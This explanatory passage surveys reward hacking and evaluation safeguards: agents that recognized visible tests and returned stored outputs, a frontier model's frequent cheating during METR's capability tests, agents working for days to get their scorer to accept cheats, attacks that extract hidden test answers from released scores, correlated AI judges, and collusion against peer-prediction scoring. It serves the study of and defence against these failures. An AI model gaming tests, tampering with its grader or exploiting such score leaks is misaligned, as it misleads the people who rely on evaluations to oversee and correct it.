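In one run on the C compiler task, the search found a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Because the search used visible scores, it then selected a different program, which recognized the visible tests and returned stored outputs. That program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Selecting on the hidden score would have kept the real compiler.

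Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the "reward hacking gap", but the gap also includes unintentional failures. Deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature separately and the features did not work together. One database, for example, passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Such a program might have the same gap even if nobody had optimized it against the visible tests, because combinations of features are harder to get right than single features.

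Claude built a compiler under human supervision for another project. It was never optimized on SpecBench, but it still had a gap of 14.5 points, mainly because it accepted invalid programs. A compiler that does not work at all can have a gap of zero. The hidden score is therefore more informative than the gap.

Adding combinations to the visible tests had mixed results. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 in the database task, but it rose by 25 points in the compiler task and hardly moved in several others. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap either. In an earlier experiment, described in an appendix by Zhao and colleagues, agents optimized *kernels*, small programs that run on graphics processors. The share of tasks with a better visible score exceeded the share with a real improvement by 26.4 percentage points after ten steps and by 57.8 points after 100.

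The earlier experiment also had agents review their own records for signs of reward hacking at some steps. Depending on how often they did this, the hacking rate on kernels either fell from 78.5% to about 60% or did not fall. Reviewing every apparent improvement was one of the better settings for kernels, but it raised the rate on a second set of tasks from 44% to 65%.

### Selecting agents on hidden scores

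Zhao and colleagues work at Weco AI, which develops AIDE, one of the search methods in the SpecBench study. In September 2026, Weco researchers reported on a system that selects agents by their hidden scores (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*). The system repeatedly rewrites the code that surrounds a language model and controls how the agent searches and what it remembers. Each version works on a set of research tasks and sees only public scores. The system then grades the results on private data and keeps the new version if its grade is the best so far. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778.

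The researchers then looked for reward hacking on kernels, which had played no part in the selection. Each agent optimized a kernel's speed in isolation, and the researchers measured the kernel's speed again while training a complete neural network. They counted a kernel as a hack if it had seemed faster in isolation but crashed or lost more than half of the speedup in the full training run. The hacking rate was 55% for the original agent and 32% for the final version, compared with 39% for an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years.

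Selection on hidden scores thus improved the agent without making this kind of hacking more common. The evidence that it reduces hacking is weaker. With only 38 combinations of kernel and network, the improvement amounts to about nine combinations, and the advantage over the staff's agent to about three. The experiment also did not identify the cause. One possibility is an instruction in the final version's prompts telling the model that its score will depend on private data and that it should prefer solutions that generalize. A new rule for passing over lucky high scores can't explain the better results on the other benchmarks, because replaying those runs showed that it never changed the agent's choice.

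The private tests were only partly sealed, because the program proposing the rewrites saw the grades of earlier versions. One of its changes also repaired a scoring script that had crashed whenever any test case failed. The repair was legitimate, but it means that the agent's code could affect its own grade. However, the final version matched or beat the staff's agent on four outside benchmarks, so a faulty grade or overfitting to the private data can't explain all of the improvement.

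### Cheating during capability tests

Cheating can also make a test score hard to interpret when nobody is using it for training or selection. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than with any public model it had evaluated on the same agent software. The result depended heavily on how it counted those attempts:

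| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust, according to R&D World, an industry magazine. Discarding the attempts removes data from some of the most informative tasks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. Counting them as failures may underestimate the model if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Even the lowest estimate is too high if METR failed to detect some of the cheating. OpenAI's communications and legal staff reviewed and approved METR's account.

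In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported on an incident involving OpenAI agents during an evaluation. The agents worked for days on getting their scorer to accept cheats, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Developers therefore need to protect the scorer as well as the answers. Even then, a policy may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

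### How scores leak

Even a perfectly protected test reveals something each time the developer releases a score. Suppose a hidden test has 200 yes-or-no questions and the developer reports the exact number of correct answers. An optimizer can submit a list of guesses, change one answer, and resubmit. If the score goes up, the new answer is right, and if it goes down, the old one was. By repeating this for each question, the optimizer learns every answer in at most 201 submissions and can then get a perfect score without solving any of the questions. A team that tries many variants of a model and keeps the ones with better scores extracts the same kind of information more slowly, even if nobody intends to cheat.

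Two well-known defenses date from 2015. The *reusable holdout*, from Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, compares a model's score on the hidden data with its score on the training data. If the two roughly agree, the developer sees only the training score. If they differ, the developer sees the hidden score with random noise added. After a limited number of such differences, the hidden data needs replacing. The developer therefore learns from most queries only that the model has not noticeably overfitted.

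The *Ladder*, from Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, is a rule under which a competition leaderboard reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. In the 200-question example with a margin of five questions, changing a single answer would usually leave the reported score unchanged. The optimizer would have to find a change that gains at least five correct answers at once, which is much harder by guesswork.

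### The sealed-audit theorem

*Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) proves a limit on how much false progress a hidden test can report. The test is a *panel* of n items drawn at random from a larger population. A model's *loss* on an item measures how poor its prediction is, from 0 to R. The model's true loss is its average loss over the whole population, which is estimated by the panel loss, its average over the panel. After each training step, the reported progress is the fall in panel loss, which is negative if the loss has risen.

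Let Δ be the panel's worst error, the largest difference between panel loss and true loss for any model that training could reach. The proof is short:

1. Adding up the progress from all the steps gives the panel loss at the start minus the panel loss at the end, because the values in between cancel.
2. The panel loss at the start is at most Δ above the true loss at the start.
3. The panel loss at the end is at most Δ below the true loss at the end.
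4. Total reported progress therefore exceeds true progress by at most 2Δ.

For example, if the panel reports total progress of 1.5 and its worst error is 0.2, the model has truly improved by at least 1.1. The number of steps does not matter, because only the first and last models enter the calculation.

Losses must count as well as gains. If the developer rewards improvements but ignores setbacks, a model can repeatedly earn rewards by getting worse and then recovering. In one of Mittal and Gupta's experiments, total progress under this rule was 1.42, even though the model had become slightly worse. The panel must also stay the same. When Mittal and Gupta instead scored an agent on data from its own training stream, the reported progress was about 40 times that on the sealed panel.

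The limit is useful only if Δ is small, which depends on how many models training could reach. If there are N of them, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

2Δ ≤ 2R · √(ln(2N/δ) / (2n)).

Mittal and Gupta's main experiments used 512 items for each type of puzzle and a loss range of about 4.6. With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 reachable models, the limit is 2 × 4.6 × √(ln 40,000 / 1,024), or about 0.94. With 10¹⁰⁰ reachable models, it is about 4.4, which is almost no guarantee because the panel loss can't fall by more than 4.6 anyway. Bringing the limit back to 0.94 would take about 11,300 items.

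A number like 10¹⁰⁰ may seem unrealistic, but feedback can produce it quickly. Suppose each released score has 1,000 possible values and the optimizer uses it to choose the next model. There are then 1,000 possible second models, a million possible third models, and about 10⁹⁹ possible models after 33 scores. The formula gives these limits for a panel of 512 items, if the optimizer learns about the panel only from the released results:

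| Results released before the final model | Reachable models | Limit on false progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 (first and last) | 0.60 |
| 10 pass-or-fail verdicts | About 2,000 | 0.97 |
| 33 pass-or-fail verdicts | About 17 billion | 1.50 |
| 10 scores with 1,000 possible values | About 10³⁰ | 2.45 |
| 33 scores with 1,000 possible values | About 10⁹⁹ | 4.38 |

These are worst cases, and an ordinary team would not use every bit of feedback to overfit. But they show why the precision of a score matters, since thirty-three pass-or-fail verdicts allow less overfitting in the worst case than ten precise scores.

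The formula also helps explain why selecting with a test is safer than training on it. A developer who trains 1,000 models without using the panel and then picks the best can reach only those 1,000 models, however large each one is. Training directly on the panel can reach any model that fits its items. When Mittal and Gupta trained on a panel of 24 items, measured progress on the panel was 2.39, while the loss on fresh items got worse by 1.50.

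A sealed panel can even guide training if the feedback is limited enough. Mittal and Gupta mixed 24 families of learnable puzzles with eight families of random noise and compared signals for choosing which family a model should practice on next. When the signal was the size of the model's errors, the model spent 50% of its practice on noise, which always produces errors, and reached 33.8% accuracy on the learnable puzzles. When the signal was progress on the sealed panel, it spent 22% of its practice on noise and reached 38.7%. Choosing families at random gave 37.6%, so the benefit was modest.

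### What happens when a panel is reused

Mittal and Gupta also attacked a panel of 200 items by submitting 8,000 queries and using each score to choose the next change. They measured how far progress on the reused panel exceeded progress on fresh items, and compared this gap with a limit of 1.64:

| Rule for releasing scores | Gap | Runs in which the gap exceeded 1.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score every time | 3.24 | 20 of 20 |
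| Score on a fresh subsample | 1.37 | 0 of 20 |
| Ladder | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| Rounded score | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| One release only | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |

The gap of 3.24 is consistent with the theorem. The formula gives a limit of 1.64 for 8,000 models chosen in advance, with δ = 0.05. But the attacker chose each model in response to earlier scores, and exact scores make far more than 8,000 models reachable. Counting only the models a team has tried can therefore badly underestimate how worn a test is.

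The four other rules held, but a different attack might have done better against some of them. The gap with fresh subsamples was not far below the limit. Rounding hides small changes only when the score is not near a rounding boundary, so in the 200-question example, an optimizer that found a list of answers right at a boundary could again learn from changing one answer at a time. Rounding and the Ladder also hide small real improvements, so a developer who relies on them learns less about the model.

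Larger panels also helped. With exact scores, the attack exceeded the limit in every run on panels of up to 800 items and in no run on panels of 3,200 or more. These experiments used a simplified puzzle and small models. For a large neural network, the number of models that training could reach may be unknown, and Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that the limit becomes meaningless if the network can memorize the panel.

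The theorem also covers only chance differences between a panel and the population it came from. If that population rarely contains an input that exposes an error, as with the contest problems that three heuristics passed, even a perfectly sealed panel will probably miss the error. A developer can replace a worn panel with new items from the same source, but catching errors that the source rarely exposes requires a different kind of test, such as SpecBench's combinations of features.

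## Several checks stacked

No single check catches every error, so developers often use several and accept an output only if it passes them all. Suppose each of three checks passes 10% of bad outputs. If their mistakes are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of bad outputs pass all three. Each check also rejects some good outputs, so a stack of checks rejects more of them. If each passes 95% of good outputs, three independent checks together pass 86%.

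Now suppose that 5% of the 10,000 bad outputs share a flaw that none of the three checks can detect. These 500 pass all three. Each check still passes 10% of bad outputs overall if it passes about 5.3% of the other 9,500. Only one or two of those pass all three checks, so the stack admits about 501 bad outputs, fifty times as many as before, although each check performs just as well when tested alone. Adding a fourth check that also misses the shared flaw would still leave about 500, while adding one that catches 90% of the outputs with that flaw would leave about 50.

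Search makes the shared flaw more common. Only one bad output in 20 has it at first, but nearly all the bad outputs that pass the stack have it. Training on the stack's verdict reinforces whatever passes. If half of the policy's bad outputs come to have the flaw, that half will pass the stack.

### The effective number of judges

When the checks are judges whose scores a developer averages, a simple formula gives the cost of their shared errors. For J judges with equally variable errors and an average correlation of ρ between those errors, the *effective number of judges* is

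J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

Averaging the scores of correlated judges is only as accurate as averaging the scores of a smaller number of independent judges. Nine judges with a correlation ρ of 0.5 count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5), or 1.8, independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, or 2 here. If the correlation were 0.1, the nine judges would count as five.

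### How far search can inflate the winner

Afrin and Shihab, whose proof shows that disagreement cannot reveal a shared error, also calculate how much such errors can matter under best-of-K selection. The winning candidate's score exceeds its true quality by the ensemble's error on that candidate, which is at most the largest error among all K candidates. Suppose these errors average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. A limit on the expected overrating then follows in four steps:

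1. For any positive number λ, the exponential of λ times the largest error is at most the sum of the exponentials of λ times each error.
2. By the assumption about tails, each term in this sum averages at most exp(λ²v/2), so the sum averages at most K times that.
3. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ shows that the largest error averages at most (ln K)/λ + λv/2.
4. This limit is smallest when λ = √(2 ln K / v), where it equals √(2v ln K).

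For an ensemble, v is one judge's error variance divided by the effective number of judges. The table gives the limit in standard deviations of a single judge's error:

| Judges | Effective number | K = 1,000 | K = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 3.72 | 5.26 |
| Nine, correlation 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.77 | 3.92 |
| Nine, independent | 9 | 1.24 | 1.75 |

The limit grows slowly with search, but correlation between judges removes most of the benefit of adding more. The limit that a single judge reaches at 1,000 candidates is reached by nine correlated judges at about 250,000 candidates. Nine independent judges would reach it only at 10²⁷ candidates.

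These are upper limits, and typical overrating is lower. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations with normally distributed errors, it never averaged more than 56% of the limit. They found that a panel of four real judges counted as only about 1.5 judges. In their test on 120 math problems, five judges together overrated the winning answer measurably less than single judges did, but the share of winning answers that were correct rose by only 2.8 percentage points, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

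The limit depends on light tails, so the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues analyze could break it. The errors must also stay calibrated while the search adapts. Afrin and Shihab allow the search to choose each candidate based on earlier scores, but only if the next candidate's error, given the search's history, still averages zero and is no more widely spread than before. Training can easily violate this condition. If a policy learns a style that all nine judges overrate by four standard deviations, even one answer in that style exceeds every limit in the table for 1,000 candidates. Afrin and Shihab therefore exclude policies that keep changing in training, where calibration can fail.

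### Shared errors between language models

The benefit of a stack thus depends on how often real models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard and 71 models on about 14,000 from another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Choosing among the wrong options at random would have given 13% and 33%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did accurate models from different companies.

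Some of this agreement may have harmless causes. Certain wrong options are more tempting than others, and mistakes in the answer key can again look like shared errors.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the other models. The judge overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted any mistake it had also made. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own answer was wrong.

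Accurate models agree often simply because they are usually right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure similarity as

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what independent models of the same accuracy would show. They compute observed agreement from the probability each model gives to each option, so two different wrong answers count as disagreement.

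Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version. They also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. A stronger judge may therefore share more of a strong policy's blind spots than a weak judge would.

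*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applies the formula for the effective number to nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items with 100 human labels each. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even when the models were unanimous, they disagreed with the human majority 9.1% of the time.

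The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and the roughly 94% predicted if the judges were independent. Keeping only one judge per company lowered the effective number of judges to 1.93, and in each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

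Many of the items are ambiguous, so a judge might be marked wrong for a reasonable minority reading. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still counted as only 2.67 judges. In a separate test, where judges chose the better of two responses, the figure was 1.99. Judges of long answers or computer code may behave differently.

### The chance that every check fails together

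The effective number describes the error of an average, not the chance that every check in a stack passes the same bad output. Suppose again that three checks each pass 100 of 1,000 bad outputs, and that any two of them have exactly 10 passes in common. Independence predicts the same overlap for each pair, so every pairwise correlation is zero. If the same 10 outputs pass all three checks, the stack's false pass rate is 1%. If each pair has a different 10 in common, no output passes all three and the rate is zero. Full independence would give 0.1%.

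In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proves that this ambiguity exists for any group of three or more models and measures its effect. All 67 models in the study were wrong on 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems, or 5.2% (interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A standard statistical model fitted to the average pairwise correlation predicted 2.1%, and a version fitted to every pair separately predicted 2.3%. The predictions matched the observed rate for two models but fell further below it as the group grew. Chen attributes this gap to problems that cause every model to fail at once, like the shared flaw in the three-check example.

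Grading errors could explain part of the gap. Chen's automatic grader marked the best of the 67 models correct on only 83.6% of the problems. That is slightly below the 85.2% that a 7-billion-parameter model reached by majority vote in one of the TTRL experiments. A grader that rejects correct answers for their format would make all the models appear to fail together.

Question format also matters, because multiple-choice tests can hide a shared blind spot. Among dozens of models choosing from a few options, at least one will often guess correctly. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that all 52 models tested got wrong. When models had to answer such questions without seeing the options, all of them failed on 10 of 79. Even so, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports 160 ten-option questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models answered incorrectly, sometimes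 with the same wrong answer.

A developer can avoid estimating correlations by running the whole stack on bad outputs and counting how many pass every check. To show with 95% confidence that the stack passes fewer than 0.1% of bad outputs, the developer would need to test about 3,000 and find that none pass. As with any calibration, further training could invalidate the result.

### A diagnostic that shared features with the reward

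Two checks can also fail together because they measure the same features, even if training uses only one of them. For example, in *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on yes-or-no legal questions, with a reward that counted citations, legal jargon and words but ignored whether the answer was right. They also computed a diagnostic, the Confidence Theater Score, which rates how lawyerly a response looks from 0 to 1. Training never used this score, but the score combined the same three counts and depended almost entirely on length.

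Before training, the diagnostic's scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. Afterward, nearly every response scored about 0.99, so the diagnostic could no longer distinguish between them. A developer could have taken the rise in the average score from 0.84 to 0.98 as a warning. But once the reward had made responses long enough, the diagnostic reached its ceiling and could not register further change.

Accuracy fell from 50.0%, which is chance level, to 7.2%, because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, and the software capped responses at 256 tokens. Responses averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training, so many may have been cut off before the answer. Sahoo and Shenk cannot tell this apart from the model learning to avoid giving an answer, and they trained only one model, once. This ambiguity matters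 less for the diagnostic, because longer responses push it to its ceiling under either explanation.

Another check in the study tested whether the cases the model cited had plausible names. To pass, a name needed little more than two parties with at least three letters each. All 12 names extracted from the trained model's responses passed, including *Boxx v. Long*, which appeared five times. Looking up each case in a legal database would have tested whether it existed, which the reward did not measure.

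### Deterministic gates before learned judges

A database lookup follows a fixed rule that persuasive writing cannot influence. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, proposes giving such deterministic checks a veto over learned judges. The proposal comes from experience with a commercial system that improves the prompts of AI agents, mostly for reviewing contracts. Each round goes as follows:

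1. One language model diagnoses the agent's failures, and another proposes an edit to its prompt.
2. Mechanical gates reject the edit if it is too large, tells the agent to use forbidden tools or breaks the required output format.
3. A third language model reviews the edit, but it cannot overrule the gates.
4. The system applies the edit, reruns the agent's tests and undoes the edit if the pass rate falls.

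An edit must pass every step, so changing the order would not by itself change which edits survive. Putting the cheap steps first saves money. In one run, the models' discussion took about 15,000 tokens and the tests took about 45 million. The protection comes from letting any step reject an edit. If the system averaged the verdicts instead, an edit that failed one step could make up for it with a strong verdict from the reviewer.

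An early prototype shows what the gates are for. The prototype was tuning a judge of software quality, and one edit replaced the judge's scoring guide with a placeholder. The scoring script then could not read the judge's replies, so it filled in 3 out of 5 every time. This happened to be closer to the human ratings than the judge's real scores, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the system adopted the edit.

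Over about 50 rounds, Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals. Six were edits that the reviewer approved but that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Only the expensive rerun caught these, because they had also passed the mechanical gates. The 13 also include the placeholder edit, which Wahi elsewhere says only a human audit caught. In two other cases, a gate rejected edits for containing too many examples, although the editing model's instructions allowed that many.

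Wahi also uses *canaries*, test cases that no honest agent can pass, so that a perfect score triggers an audit. The idea came from an accident in which agents with access to cached answer keys scored 47 out of 47 on one set of tests, including a case whose expected answer made no sense. Without the keys, the score was 68%. An agent could still defeat a canary by failing it on purpose.

The gates leave questions of meaning to the learned reviewer, such as whether a new rule will work on unfamiliar contracts or only fits the test cases. They also miss forbidden instructions phrased in ways the scan does not cover. After a rejection, the editing model sees the reviewer's objections and can try again, up to three attempts in total, which helps it learn what the reviewer accepts.

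Even the rerun is not fully deterministic, because on some tasks another language model decides whether the agent passes. In one case, the system learned to fill the agent's explanations with words that such a judge favored. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects. All these observations come from one family of models and from test sets that mostly have fewer than 20 cases.

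Optimization can also reduce how much the gates contribute. Suppose half of all bad edits break a mechanical rule, the gates catch all of these, and the reviewer passes 10% of the rest. Together, the gates and the reviewer pass 5% of bad edits. Once the editing model learns to follow the mechanical rules, they pass 10%, the same as the reviewer would alone. The gates are still worth keeping, because without them the rule-breaking edits could return, but they catch none of the remaining bad edits.

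## Peer prediction with a weak model as judge

More checks do not help much if a policy can still gain by fooling them. *Peer prediction* tries to remove that gain by scoring each participant's answer on how much it helps predict what another participant said, so nobody needs to know the truth. If honest answers earn the highest score, optimizing for the score should not favor dishonest ones. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the method to language models with a far weaker model as the judge. They claim that it resists deception better as the evaluated models become stronger relative to the judge, which is the opposite of what the argument about stronger optimizers implies.

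### Paying people for honest reports

Peer prediction comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people do what the designer wants. A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if each participant does best by reporting honestly.

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) shows why paying people when their reports agree can encourage them to lie. Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or poor, and 85% of customers like a good product while 45% like a poor one. A customer who disliked the product should still expect a 54% chance that the next customer will like it, so a customer paid for agreement will claim to have liked it.

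Miller and colleagues instead convert each report into a forecast of the next customer's report and score the forecast. A report of "disliked" becomes a 54% forecast that the next customer will like the product, and "liked" becomes a 71% forecast. The score is the logarithm of the probability the forecast assigned to the next customer's actual report. On average, a customer who disliked the product scores −0.69 for the honest report and −0.75 for the false one. The honest report scores higher because a logarithmic score is highest, on average, when the forecast matches what the forecaster expects.

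This method requires the designer to know the underlying probabilities. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) avoids this requirement by asking people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. Answers that are more common than predicted get high scores.

Qiu and colleagues illustrate the idea behind such methods with a question from the 1982 SAT, an American college entrance exam. How many times does a circle of radius 1 turn as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3? The right answer is 4, but 3 seems obvious, and even the exam's author believed it. Suppose 70% of people say 3 and 30% say 4, and people predicted on average that only 10% would say 4. The answer 4 then scores ln(0.30/0.10), or 1.10, and 3 scores ln(0.70/0.90), or −0.25, so the method picks 4, whereas a majority vote would pick 3. It works here because people who know the right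 answer can foresee the common mistake, while people who make the mistake don't foresee the right answer.

### The protocol for language models

Qiu and colleagues call the models that answer questions *participants* and the model that makes predictions the *expert*. The expert may be much weaker than the participants. Scoring goes as follows:

1. Every participant answers the question.
2. One participant becomes the *source* and another the *target*.
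3. The expert estimates the probability of the target's exact answer without seeing the source's.
4. The expert reads the source's answer and estimates the probability again.
5. The source earns the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.
6. The procedure repeats for every pair of participants and every expert, and each participant's earnings add up.

For source s, targets t and experts j, the total is

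S = Σₜ Σⱼ [ln Prⱼ(Aₜ | Aₛ) − ln Prⱼ(Aₜ)],

where Aₛ and Aₜ are the two answers. The expert also sees three earlier questions with the answers that the source and target gave, so it can learn how the two are related.

Suppose Alice and Bob answer a question for which yes and no are equally likely. Each believes the right answer 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, so their beliefs match 68% of the time. An expert that knows this gives each of Bob's possible answers a probability of 50% before seeing Alice's answer, and gives the one that matches hers 68% afterward. Alice earns ln(0.68/0.50), or 0.31, if Bob's answer matches, and ln(0.32/0.50), or −0.45, if it doesn't.

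| Alice reports | Bob reports | Answers match | Alice's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her belief | His belief | 68% | 0.07 |
| A random answer | His belief | 50% | −0.07 |
| The opposite of her belief | His belief | 32% | −0.21 |
| The opposite of her belief | The opposite of his belief | 68% | 0.07 |

As long as Bob is honest, Alice does best by being honest too.

However, the score can't show which of the two is more honest. By Bayes' rule, Alice's answer raises the probability of Bob's by the same factor as Bob's raises the probability of Alice's, so an ideal expert gives both the same score. If only Alice lies, both scores fall equally. Incentive compatibility concerns how one participant's score would change if they acted differently, whereas a developer who ranks models compares different participants. With three or more participants, the developer can rank them, because a liar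 loses points on every pair and an honest participant loses points only on pairs with the liar.

### What the theorem proves

The main theorem makes the strong assumptions that all participants and experts share the same correct beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is, and that each participant's report depends only on its own private answer. Under these assumptions, Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone being honest is a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no participant can raise its expected score by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. They also prove that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score.

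The proof has two parts. First, if one participant lies, the expert bases its forecast on the wrong answer. This lowers the average score by a KL divergence between the right forecast and the wrong one, which is never negative. Second, the average score from a pair at equilibrium equals the *mutual information* of the two reports, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Altering an answer cannot add information about someone else's answer, so no joint strategy built from the private answers scores higher on average than honesty.

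Honesty is not the only equilibrium, though. In the last row of the table, Alice and Bob both lie and earn exactly what they would earn by being honest. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that, for a large class of mechanisms that don't know the participants' shared beliefs in advance, honesty can never earn strictly more than certain equilibria in which everyone swaps the labels in the same way. The theorem for language models also doesn't establish that honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the others do. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) calls mechanisms with this stronger guarantee *dominantly truthful*.

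The method does discourage one bad equilibrium. If every participant always gives the same answer, nobody gains by deviating, but the expert already expects that answer, so the score is zero. A majority-vote reward instead gives full marks to a model that answers 0 to every question. According to *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016), early peer-prediction mechanisms had uninformative equilibria in which participants scored higher than they would by being honest. In the product example, customers who always report "liked" score −0.34 each, while honest customers average −0.63.

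Real models do not share the same beliefs, so Qiu and colleagues prove a second theorem for participants and experts whose beliefs vary. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, with at most ε to gain by deviating, if there are enough of both. With probability 1 − δ, it suffices that each group has at least

(16C/ε) · ln(C/ε + |A|/δ)

members, where |A| is the number of possible answers and C measures how strongly answers depend on one another and how much beliefs differ. For a four-option question with C = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this means about 1,470 participants and 1,470 experts. For free text of up to about 1,000 characters, the same values give more than a million. Smaller groups may work, but the theorem does not cover them, and the main experiments used four participants or so and often a single expert.

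### Training with a very weak expert

In the training experiment, the participants were four copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one of which was instructed to deceive. The expert was SmolLM, a model with 135 million parameters. The questions came from a pool of 37,079 in 85 subject areas, including mathematics, science, law and general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues used the answer keys only to measure accuracy.

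They first damaged an 8-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then recovered most of the lost accuracy by direct preference optimization on 120,000 pairs, each containing a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer. This worked better than training on pairs chosen by asking a model to grade the answers directly, even when the grader had 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as the expert.

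The repaired model knew how to answer before the deceptive fine-tuning damaged it, and three of the four participants were honest copies of the same base model. The result therefore shows that the score can identify useful training examples among mostly honest answers, but not that training with it can teach a model something it never knew. Peer-prediction training had little effect on models that had not been fine-tuned to deceive.

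### Deception and the capability gap

To study the capability gap, Qiu and colleagues told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to give false but convincing answers. These participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had from 135 million to 7 billion. They measured the gap as the ratio of the participants' size to the expert's. They measured resistance to deception by how well a simple logistic regression model could tell from the scores which answers were honest, using its cross-entropy loss.

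Peer prediction's resistance to deception increased with the size gap between the participants and the expert, and remained strong when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. Direct grading did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times larger than the grader. Qiu and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out the answer alone and learns little from a witness, but a weak juror has to rely on the witness, so an honest one helps a lot and a dishonest one does a lot of damage. In the games discussed later, by contrast, a wider gap hurts the overseer.

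The trend is less regular in a separate test with two participants, one honest and one deceptive. The table gives the share of questions on which the honest one scored higher, where chance is 50%:

| Expert | Qwen 7B participants | Qwen 1.5B participants |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 74.1% | 80.6% |
| Qwen 3B | 44.3% | 62.4% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 76.9% | 73.2% |
| Qwen 0.5B | 80.3% | 74.3% |
| SmolLM 360M | 78.5% | 65.5% |

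The smallest experts did well with the 7-billion-parameter participants, but the 3-billion-parameter expert did worse than chance. With the smaller participants, the best expert was nearly five times their size. Model family and other details evidently matter as well as the size ratio between expert and participants. An ideal expert would give two participants equal scores, so the theorem cannot explain why any of these experts ranked the honest one higher. They must have done so because they differ from the ideal expert.

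### Shared cues and coordinated answers

The claim that no equilibrium pays more than honesty depends on each participant having only its private answer to work with. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that this is often false. Students who grade one another's essays can see an essay's length at a glance. If they all grade by length, they agree perfectly without reading anything. The researchers prove that when such cues exist, no mechanism can guarantee that honesty pays best if it uses only the participants' reports and no knowledge of how their information is related.

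The same thing can happen with Alice and Bob. Suppose both answer according to a cue that is unrelated to the truth and points to yes half the time. Once the expert learns that their answers always match, each scores ln(1/0.50), or 0.69, ten times the honest average. The trick fails if the expert can also read the cue, because it can then predict Bob's answer without Alice's. A wide capability gap could make this problem worse, since strong participants may detect patterns that a weak expert can't.

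This can happen even if the participants don't conspire. Two models with similar training may make the same subtle mistake. If the expert could not have predicted it, each model's wrong answer helps to predict the other's, and both earn a high score. The comparisons of hundreds of models showed that language models share many errors.

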